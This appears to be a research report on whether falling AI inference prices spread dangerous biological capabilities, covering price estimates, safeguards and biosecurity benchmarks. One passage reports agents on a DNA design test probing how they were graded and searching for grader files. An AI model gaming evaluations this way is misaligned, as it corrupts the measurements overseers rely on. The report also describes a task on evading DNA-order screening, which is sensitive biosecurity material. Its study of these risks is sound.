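# Falling inference costs and the spread of dangerous biological capabilities among AI users

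## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce answers, as distinct from training, the one-off computation that sets the model's internal numbers. Inference at any given level of ability gets cheaper every year, and some researchers and company executives conclude that help with dangerous biology will reach many people faster than companies and governments can monitor its use. That conclusion depends not only on the price trend but also on biology, access to models, human skill and the speed of institutions, all of which are harder to measure than a price.

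### Tokens, weights and design tools

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and companies charge by the token. Processing each token takes arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A user can often get a better answer from the same model by letting it do more arithmetic per request, for instance by having it write out long reasoning before it replies. When prices fall, more people can afford to use a model, and each of them can afford more computation per query. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists open questions about both effects: where it would be dangerous for a malicious actor to run more inference, and what low inference costs imply for the spread of capabilities.

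The falling cost is the price of a fixed capability, meaning the lowest price at which anyone can buy a stated score on a stated test at a given date. The price of using a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at that date, need not fall. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* similarly argues that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of replicating a given level of performance drops dramatically once somebody has reached it. Cheaper training increases the number of organisations that can make a capable model, whereas cheaper inference increases the number of people who can afford to run one. The two trends share some causes, such as better chips, but each needs its own evidence.

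Most people use hosted models, which run on a company's servers. The company can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can also run a misuse classifier, a smaller model that flags or blocks suspected misuse in requests and answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without telling anyone. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a hosted model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

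A biological design tool is a specialised model that learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, rather than from text. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, generates new protein structures to a specification. These tools are much harder to use than a chatbot. The reporter who wrote Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) has a doctorate in neuroscience and still struggled to make sense of the entries in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's database of predicted protein shapes. Many design tools are already freely available. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, cites an analysis in which 82.5 per cent of 57 leading tools had at least one open-source component. Lack of expertise has probably kept more people from using these tools than lack of money or permission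 has.

### What "dangerous" means in policy

Policy documents use "dangerous biological capability" for two kinds of help from a model. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for AI developers from an organisation that evaluates models, includes both enabling non-experts to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon and helping experts to develop one of the highest severity. The novice in such definitions may have somewhat more training than a typical member of the public. In OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it could give meaningful assistance to "novice actors with basic relevant training" and so enable them to create biological or chemical threats. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the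 associated risks.

Both kinds of help are forms of uplift, which means what a person can do with an AI model beyond what they could do with the internet and other existing tools. A model that recites a textbook has knowledge but gives no uplift to someone who could have read the textbook.

The same knowledge is useful in medicine. Chan and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how well variants of the virus would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A developer cannot remove such abilities from a model without also denying them to vaccine designers. In response, OpenAI in 2025 trained its models to give the public high-level explanations while withholding step-by-step laboratory detail, and planned fuller access for vetted institutions. Companies call this arrangement trusted access.

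### From Sandbrink's distinction to the safeguards of 2025

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" and framed the debate. Jonas Sandbrink, then at the University of Oxford, argued that language models and design tools pose different risks. A language model can gather scattered knowledge, explain it to a non-expert and help when an experiment fails, so it mainly lowers barriers, letting more people do what a few already can. A design tool mainly raises the ceiling of harm, because it extends what skilled people can make. He feared the combination most, since it would let more people cause that greater harm. He also called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies that compare people using AI with people using only the internet.

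The line between the two classes has since blurred. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that coding agents, language models that write and run software for a user, have matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send their biological questions to agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. An agent that operates a design tool uses tokens at every step, so the price of inference becomes part of the price of using the tool.

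Two companies acted on the worry in 2025 before they had proof. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). These included classifiers that watch requests and answers in real time for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model's abilities required these protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if they proved unnecessary. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, though the *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI repeated the decision and the caveat for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

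These decisions are evidence that two companies could no longer rule out AI models turning novices into bioterrorists. People often cite them as evidence that the models can do so, which is a stronger claim. Anthropic's position has since become slightly firmer. According to Transformer, the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with the same level of protection "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", though it remained unsure how test results translate into real-world uplift. The classifiers cover only models that run on the companies' own systems.

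### Five links

Put in full, the claim about cheap inference has five links:

1. The price of a fixed capability falls.
2. The capabilities that become cheap include dangerous biology.
3. These capabilities reach places where nobody monitors their use.
4. People who use them there gain real ability.
5. Monitoring and other defences adapt more slowly than all this happens.

The conclusion depends on all of these conditions. If prices stopped falling, dangerous help would stay with those who can already pay for it. If prices fall but the cheap models are poor at biology, the public gets cheap help with tasks such as writing and coding, but not with dangerous biology. If the dangerous capability stays on hosted models, their owners have logs of its use, however many people use it. If the models give users nothing they could not have found with a search engine, wide access adds no capable attackers.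 And if defences improve faster than access spreads, more people may become able to do harm while the amount of harm they can do shrinks.

The claim holds only if every link does, so it is less likely than it may seem. Someone who gave each of the five links an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 33 per cent. The links are also matters of degree, so the claim could hold for people with some laboratory training but not for complete beginners.

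Researchers can measure each link separately. They can track the lowest price of reaching a fixed test score each month, and they can score models on biology tests while varying the computation per query. They can use the time open-weight models take to match closed ones to set a date by which a capability is available outside monitored servers. To find out whether users gain ability, they can randomly assign people to work with a model or with the internet alone, and compare their laboratory results.

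Let *L* be the time from a capability's first appearance to its availability outside any monitoring, and *A* the time defenders need to prepare for it. The claim requires *A* to be longer than *L*. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) similarly ties the value of society's countermeasures to the interval between a laboratory's disclosure of a capability to governments and that capability's spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. *A* varies between defences. Anthropic believes it can correct weaknesses in its classifiers rapidly by training new ones on examples, but legal requirements can take years. An American executive order of October 2023 called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Transformer reported that, as of February 2026, no one in the United States was yet required to do so.

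### Three positions

The people who argue about the claim mostly accept that prices are falling. They part ways over how much follows from it.

The first camp holds that oversight cannot keep up with cheap inference. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that if enough of them have an easy way to kill millions, sooner or later one will do it. Kyle Chan, in a Brookings collection on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, also starts from the premise that frontier models are widely available at very low cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes the view that containment becomes infeasible once dangerous capabilities have spread.

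Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, comes closest to stating the claim formally. In his model, actor *i* has a reason to acquire an AI capability at time *t* when its value to that actor exceeds the cost of acquiring it, or *v*<sub>i</sub> > *c*(*t*). The cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. If the values stay fixed, the number of actors with a reason to acquire the capability, *N*(*t*), can therefore only grow. A control regime would tolerate access by some smaller number, *M*, and the gap between *N*(*t*) and *M* widens. The model implies growing demand for access. Concluding that harm will grow too requires further assumptions, because having an AI capability is not the same as having a weapon, and many of the new users may want the capability for ordinary work.

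Others think the real limits are laboratory skill and materials. In the same model, an attacker pays *c*(*t*) for the AI and a further cost *b* for training, equipment, supplies and failed attempts. If *b* is large and does not fall, cutting *c*(*t*) to zero changes little. In the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, stresses that genetic material is a long way from a working virus. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed veterans of cold-war weapons programmes, adds in the same article that a user who needs a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. Chan and colleagues conclude from the studies to date, including laboratory trials, that AI provides uplift, but mostly on digital rather than physical tasks.

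The dispute is over whether *b* stays constant. Much of it consists of tacit knowledge, which scientists learn through practice and seldom write down. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to help little with muscle memory, but to weaken the barrier posed by tacit knowledge that can be put into words, such as small undocumented changes to a procedure. OpenAI also describes access to laboratories and materials as a barrier that is "not absolute". Sandbrink also noted that the risk could rise without any uplift per person, because if AI makes a laboratory feat look achievable, more groups may try it and one may succeed.

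Sceptics also point to how rare biological attacks are. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer notes, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the country's deadliest modern case. This argument is more about motive than skill. Amodei replies that the people who want to kill are seldom the people who know how, and that AI could give the first group the second group's knowledge. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts fewer than a couple of dozen attacks in all of history, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge held other people back.

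A third group expects defenders to gain as much from cheap AI as attackers do, or at least thinks they can if they start early. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes to equip vetted institutions "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm", with work on vaccines, early warning and diagnostics. Toner calls the interval between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it an "adaptation buffer" (explained in *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution), and wants societies to use it to build resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. Cheaper inference also makes monitoring cheaper when AI models do the checking.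 OpenAI, for example, uses its own reasoning models to look for biological misuse.

Toner and Bernardi's group thus agree with the first camp that capabilities will spread, but deny that defences must fall behind. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences can keep up in biology, where they expect some weapons to be far easier to make than to defend against, and where the threat of retaliation does not deter a suicidal attacker. OpenAI writes in its plan that "biology is physical" and that useful progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and clinical systems. This is a difficulty for the plan, because the physical bottleneck that may hold back an attacker also holds back vaccine makers, and cheaper tokens alone are not enough to get a factory built or a clinical trial run.

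## How fast is the price of a given AI capability falling, and whom did the price exclude?

Published estimates of how fast the price of a given AI capability is falling range from about 40 per cent to a factor of 900 a year. They differ mostly because researchers priced different things: a token or a finished task, the typical model or the cheapest one, an old capability or a new one. Whether the fall matters for dangerous biology depends on how many people the old price excluded. For ordinary chatbot questions, it probably excluded very few.

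### What makes inference cheaper

A language model does about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter it uses. A company that sells inference can therefore save money by paying less for each FLOP or by using fewer of them. Better chips lower the cost of each FLOP. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls by 30 per cent a year. That alone would make tokens about 1.4 times cheaper each year.

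Smaller models need less computation per token. Developers get the same score from fewer parameters by improving the training data or by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The RAND paper *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that the model size needed for a fixed average score on six general tests fell about tenfold in a year. Developers can also reduce computation by building a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

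Lower numerical precision reduces both the memory and the arithmetic a model needs. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, but a model often works almost as well with 8 or fewer. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of this kind that lets the same hardware run models with two to three times as many parameters.

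Batching means answering many users at once. A chip that generates text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. When it serves a hundred users together, each fetch produces a hundred tokens instead of the one it would produce for a single user. A company with many users therefore pays far less per token than a person who runs the same model alone. People who host their own models miss some of the savings behind low list prices.

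Competition lowers prices without making anything more efficient. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. To separate competition from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which have little room for a markup because any firm can host them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones, so competition explains little of the fall. On a mathematics test, the cost fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold, so competition explains a much larger share of the fall.

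After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they credit algorithms with a fall of about threefold a year. This figure is what remains after the other two parts are removed, so it includes any error in estimating them. The split matters for forecasting because firms can stop undercutting each other and raise prices again, whereas an efficient model stays efficient once published.

### The price of a token

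The simplest way to measure the fall is to fix a test score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and compare the posted prices. Stanford University's AI Index 2025 did this for the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. PYMNTS reports that the price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a 286-fold fall in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year. The figure covers only one threshold, and a low one, since GPT-3.5 was far behind the best models by 2024.

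Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used the same approach at many thresholds, with data from April 2023 to March 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports the result as a fall of more than tenfold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the same study's rates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the threshold. Because the range is so wide, a single rate is of little use without the test and score it applies to.

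Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied prices across the whole market rather than only those of the cheapest models. The study combines 4,605 test scores into one capability scale covering 782 models, then uses regression to estimate how the posted price of a model of constant capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimated fall is about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The average posted price rose slightly over the period, so buyers gained by getting more capable models for about the same money.

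The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in two months of 2025, when cheap and capable new models entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The size of the fall also depends on the capability scale. Excluding six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data reduces the estimated yearly fall from 40 to 29 per cent, and the interval around the estimate then includes zero.

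Someone looking for cheap help pays less than the market average. Zhu's data also include the lowest price of a model above a fixed level of capability, which is closer to what Stanford and Epoch measured. That price fell by 37 per cent a year for models above the middle of the January 2025 range and by 57 per cent a year for models above the cutoff for its top quarter. Even the faster fall is only a factor of 2.3 a year. A likely reason is that neither level was at the frontier in January 2025, so much of the fall had already happened.

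### The cost of a finished task

A token is a poor unit when newer models use many more of them. What a user pays for a result is

cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ probability of success.

The division accounts for the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the user needs 1/*p* attempts on average.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in four. Each attempt costs 10 cents, so each success costs 40 cents on average. A later model costs 20 cents per million tokens but reasons at length, using 200,000 tokens per attempt. Each attempt now costs 4 cents and, at the same success rate, each success costs 16 cents. The token price has fallen 50-fold, but the cost per success has fallen only 2.5-fold. If the longer reasoning also raised the success rate to three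 in four, each success would cost about 5 cents, a 7.5-fold fall. If no earlier model could do the task, there is no earlier price from which to calculate a decline.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of whole test runs by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell by roughly 5 to 10 times a year from April 2024 to November 2025. These estimates are imprecise, and the 90 per cent interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 2.4 to 11.5 times a year. For a test of software repair, the central estimate is 4.7, but there is too little data to establish that the cost fell at all.

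Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per run.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference will remain an economic burden because of this rising use of tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. Both can be right, since users who always want the newest capability may pay more each year, while those who wait pay much less for the same capability.

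The fullest estimate that accounts for the number of tokens used is *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that Epoch AI published in September 2026. They found the cheapest model to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and game-playing. The cost of reaching a given score fell by 47 per cent a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. In an example from Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, OpenAI's o3 model reached one GPQA Diamond score in 2025 at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold fall.

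Claims that AI has become hundreds of thousands of times cheaper in five years go beyond these data. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch tracked the cost only from 2023 and extrapolated to earlier years.

Emberson and Roodman also found that the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly as time passes. Averaged over the five tests, it drops by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches the score and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later, equivalent to about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. One explanation, which Epoch did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

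This ageing effect explains much of the disagreement between the estimates. It also means that the steeper rates apply to a new dangerous capability, since its price would fall fastest in the first year, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

The estimated rate also depends on the period studied. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, an analysis of two programming tests, finds that the cost of reaching a given score halves about every two months, a 64-fold drop each year. In its main example, GPT-4's score on one of the tests cost about 60 cents to reach in June 2023 and later 0.14 cents with an open-weight model. Gundlach's group used data from April 2024 onward and suspects that change was unusually rapid in the early years.

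Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed work, but the data cannot show whether it rose or fell. The first version of the paper, in August 2026, reported a result per task, which the revised version of November withdraws. Zhu ran the calculation in three ways, each starting in a different month, and found that the price rose by 36 per cent a year, more than doubled each year, or fell by 38 per cent a year. The interval around each estimate includes both a rise and a fall. The estimates are weak because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they do not contradict the 13-fold figure.

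Expressed as yearly factors, the main estimates are as follows.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, in PYMNTS | Tokens, cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level | Nov 2022 – Oct 2024 | 19× |
| Cottier and colleagues, in Zhu | Tokens, cheapest model at many levels | Apr 2023 – Mar 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* | Coding tasks, cheapest model | From June 2023 | 64× |
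| Gundlach and colleagues | Test runs, best-value models | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Emberson and Roodman, in Pplware | Test questions, cheapest model | From 2023 | 13× |
| Zhu | Tokens, whole market | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.7× |

For the claim about dangerous biology, the most useful estimates track the lowest cost of reaching a given test score, taking into account how many tokens the model uses. Across several subjects, they suggest that this cost falls by a factor of between 5 and 13 a year. None of them comes from a test of dangerous biology. GPQA Diamond includes biology questions, but a model can answer those well and still be no use in a laboratory, and developers may have trained some models specifically to do well on such tests.

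### Who could not pay before?

A long conversation with a chatbot might use 10,000 tokens. At November 2022 prices that cost 20 cents, and by October 2024 the same conversation with an equally capable model cost less than a tenth of a cent. This fall of more than 99% can have given very few new people access, because almost anyone who could use the service could already afford 20 cents. Anyone unwilling to spend 20 cents on a plan to do harm is also unlikely to spend months in a laboratory carrying it out. OpenAI and Google also let people chat with some of their models for free.

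Cheaper inference can still change what people get for free. As its costs fall, a company can afford to offer a more capable model to people who would never have paid for it, but the company decides whether to do so. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* makes the general point that cheaper capability does not guarantee lower prices for users or wider access. The company can also monitor free chat.

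Long agent runs can be expensive because an agent may have to reread much of its earlier work at each step. A 500-step run that reads 50,000 tokens per step uses 25 million tokens, which costs $125 at $5 per million, before any discount for repeated text. That is enough to put off a casual user, but a 13-fold fall in price would bring it below $10.

The most expensive runs have cost far more. Gundlach and colleagues cite about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting on a set of reasoning puzzles in 2024. Not every agent bill will shrink, because users may give agents longer jobs. The consultancy Gartner expects the inference cost of a process run by agents to rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite more efficient models, according to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*.

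Price also limits how many times a user can try. If an attempt succeeds one time in a hundred, the user needs a hundred attempts on average, and cheap tokens make that affordable. However, somebody has to recognise the success. In programming an automatic test can do so for almost nothing, whereas in biology it may take an experiment. If checking one attempt costs *k*, the full cost becomes

(tokens per attempt × price per token + *k*) ÷ probability of success.

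As the token price approaches zero, this cost approaches *k* divided by the probability of success, and cheaper tokens cannot reduce it below that. Cheap inference therefore makes mass trial and error practical mainly where checking is also cheap. It is less useful to a novice who, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed out, cannot tell when the advice is bad.

Cost has probably excluded more people from self-hosting than from any other way of using AI, and self-hosting also means that no company can see how the model is used. Someone who runs a model privately has to buy or rent hardware and cannot share its cost with thousands of other users. The price they face depends on how small capable models become, not on what OpenAI charges per token.

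Puri estimates that ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for thousands of dollars, would be enough for any of the disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns in the study. Puri concludes that cost barriers are falling rapidly for malicious actors. That conclusion is convincing for fraud and propaganda, where the model's output is the means of attack and more output means more harm. But a biological attack also needs materials and laboratory work, which a model cannot provide.

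When price excludes people, it may not do so for long. Gundlach and colleagues found that a 10-cent budget bought about the same score on a mathematics test as a one-dollar budget had three months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, the cheap models improved more slowly than the best ones. They also warn that if the newest models keep getting more expensive to use, access to them may narrow to people and organisations with large budgets. This would help defenders, because relatively few users would have a new capability in its first months.

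Chan, Bucknall and colleagues argued in 2023 that more people have a reason to act when the cost falls and the benefit does not, as in Sytsma's model. They were writing about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, but the reasoning applies equally to inference. This is true of people held back only by the cost of computation, but not of those who lack expertise, because they were not short of computation in the first place.

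They still expect cheaper computation to help attackers on balance. A model that coaches its user might supply some of the missing expertise, and they doubt that the governments trying to stop attacks would gain as much. They think the main thing governments lack is sensors in the right places to trace an attack, which cheaper models do not provide. However, the first reason is a claim about uplift, which no price series can confirm.

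The effect of a price drop depends on how expensive the harmful use was, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 100 of them have the necessary skills and materials, and skill is unrelated to wealth. If the harmful use needs only a chatbot, which 950 of the 1,000 can afford, about 95 of the skilled people already have access, and making it free adds only 5. If it needs an agent run that only 100 of the 1,000 can afford, making it free raises the number of skilled people with access from about 10 to 100. In reality, people with laboratory training are more likely to have money or an institution behind them, so the gain would be smaller than tenfold.

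## What does more computation per question buy in biology?

A user who can afford more tokens can use them on a single question, which might let a model solve a problem that it can't solve in a quick reply. How much this helps depends largely on whether anyone can check the result.

### Longer reasoning, many attempts and agents

The simplest way to use more computation on a question is to let the model reason for longer. Each step it writes becomes part of the text it works from, so it can split a problem into parts or correct an earlier mistake. Another way is to have the model answer the same question many times and then choose among the answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls the first approach sequential and the second parallel. Some systems combine the two by branching into several lines of reasoning and continuing only the promising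 ones.

Their mathematical model reproduces a pattern from earlier experiments, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If a tenfold increase adds 5 points, raising a score from 50 to 60 per cent takes 100 times as much computation. With the cost of a given score falling 5- to 13-fold a year, a fixed budget would buy roughly one more tenfold increase each year. The gains must shrink before accuracy reaches 100 per cent, and the theory is general, so biology may not follow it.

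Agents add information from outside the model, which neither longer reasoning nor repeated answers can supply. An agent works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. If its code fails, for example, the agent can read the error message and try to fix the code. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to four hours and 200 messages for a single task.

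Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, a run of 100 steps finishes without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. Here too, the agent has to check its work and correct its errors to succeed more often than that.

### Fifty attempts and one correct answer

Suppose each attempt at a question succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The probability that *k* attempts include at least one correct answer is

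1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each attempt has a *p* = 5 per cent chance of being correct, fifty attempts have about a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer. At one cent per attempt, all fifty cost 50 cents.

The user now has fifty answers, of which two or three are right on average. Someone who can recognise a right answer has gone from a 5 per cent chance of finding one to a 92 per cent chance, while someone who has to pick at random still has a 5 per cent chance.

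Most users would fall somewhere between the two. Imagine a user who accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in five. About 21 per cent of the answers this user accepts are right. That is four times the rate from picking at random, but the user can raise it only with a better check, not by generating more answers.

A majority vote doesn't require checking the answers, because the user takes the most common one. Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. On a question with two possible answers, a vote among eleven attempts raises a 60 per cent chance of being right to 75 per cent, but lowers a 40 per cent chance to 25 per cent.

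The formula also overstates the benefit of repeated attempts when questions vary in difficulty. An average success rate of 5 per cent could mean that the model has a small chance on every question. It could also mean that the model always answers one question in twenty correctly and always fails the others because it lacks some fact they require, in which case fifty attempts are no better than one.

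Software can check formal proofs and programs cheaply, but much of biology can be tested only by experiment. A novice may not learn much from a failed experiment, because the instructions might have been right and the work clumsy. Suppose a novice can carry out correct instructions successfully one time in ten. Trying each of the fifty answers once would then give about a 22 per cent chance of at least one success, but it could take as many as fifty experiments, and the tokens would cost less than any other part of the project.

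Computers can check some biological work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, includes an automatically scored DNA design task from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Beam passed in 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82 per cent, and solved each of the ten problems at least once in three tries. The formula gives a similar result, a 99 per cent chance of solving any one problem in three tries. Reflection AI notes, however, that a design that passes the automatic checks may still fail in a laboratory.

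A second task measures whether agents can defeat the software that screens DNA orders. Beam averaged 28 per cent on single attempts, and 52 per cent when only the best of three attempts on each problem counted. But to identify the best attempt, Reflection AI had three other models grade every attempt against a rubric. A user with no comparable way to grade the attempts would not have known which one to choose.

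### What the biology tests ask

The best-known public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they asked about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and then removed sensitive material.

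Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. Li and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model can help, because it may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. They also designed the test to measure how well developers can remove hazardous knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities.

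The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about experiments that have gone wrong. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the test's release, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists, who drew many questions from problems in their own work and tried to make them hard to answer with a search engine. SecureBio then tested experts on questions from their own specialities, excluding any they had written or reviewed, and they averaged 22 per cent.

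Strict scoring makes that figure look worse than it is. In the format SecureBio recommends for the current version, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one, so a person who understands most of a problem can easily score nothing for it. Four statements allow 16 possible selections, and ten allow 1,024.

Models had already passed the average expert by April 2025, when AI Frontiers reported that GPT-4o did better than 53 per cent of the experts and OpenAI's o3 better than 95 per cent. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 per cent, which the Hindustan Times described as level with teams of top virologists.

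SecureBio revised the VCT in July 2026 and now has a family of related tests. Reflection AI ran four of them on Beam and twelve other open-weight models, leaving out the questions with images. On all four tests, the best model scored well above the human reference.

| Test | What it covers | Questions used | Human experts | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 200 | Median below 33% | 59% |
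| World-Class Biology | Research problems, answered in free text | 96 | Mean below 14% | 48% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, revised | Virology troubleshooting | 107 | 21% | 56% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | Median below 31% | 61% |

The 56 per cent in the table and the 55 to 61 per cent from May come from different versions of the VCT, so comparing them cannot show how far open-weight models trail hosted ones.

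Models do less well when they must write the answer themselves. ProtocolQA asks models how to fix a serious error that has been introduced into a published laboratory procedure. On the multiple-choice version, o3 scored 78 per cent and human experts 79 per cent, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a median of 42 per cent for these experts. The best model, o3, scored below that. The two versions don't use exactly the same questions, and newer models may have closed the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that experts have a real advantage over models that the multiple-choice version didn't show.

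### What the scores can and cannot support

The first worry about any public test is contamination. If its questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data, the model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. WMDP is especially exposed because all its questions are publicly available online. Private questions reduce the problem, but a model that can browse the web may find an answer during the test. More computation makes this easier by letting the model search for longer. When OpenAI let models browse during a test of 350 unpublished virology questions, it blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and had people review every flagged run.

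Agents can also try to find out how they are being graded. Reflection AI examined its agents' work on the DNA design task and found that several had speculated about how the grader worked, and some had searched the computer for files that might reveal more. They found nothing useful, and one of the top-scoring models never searched. In a less carefully built test, extra hours of agent time could raise the score without improving the biology.

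A test also becomes less informative when most models do well on it. On WMDP, OpenAI's o1 model had already scored about 87 per cent by April 2025, against 60 per cent for experts, which leaves little room to detect progress. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test leaves plenty of room, with a best score of only 61 per cent, but all thirteen open-weight models beat the expert reference and the top five are within one point of each other. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about how a new model compares with existing ones from a claim that it "outperforms experts" on this test.

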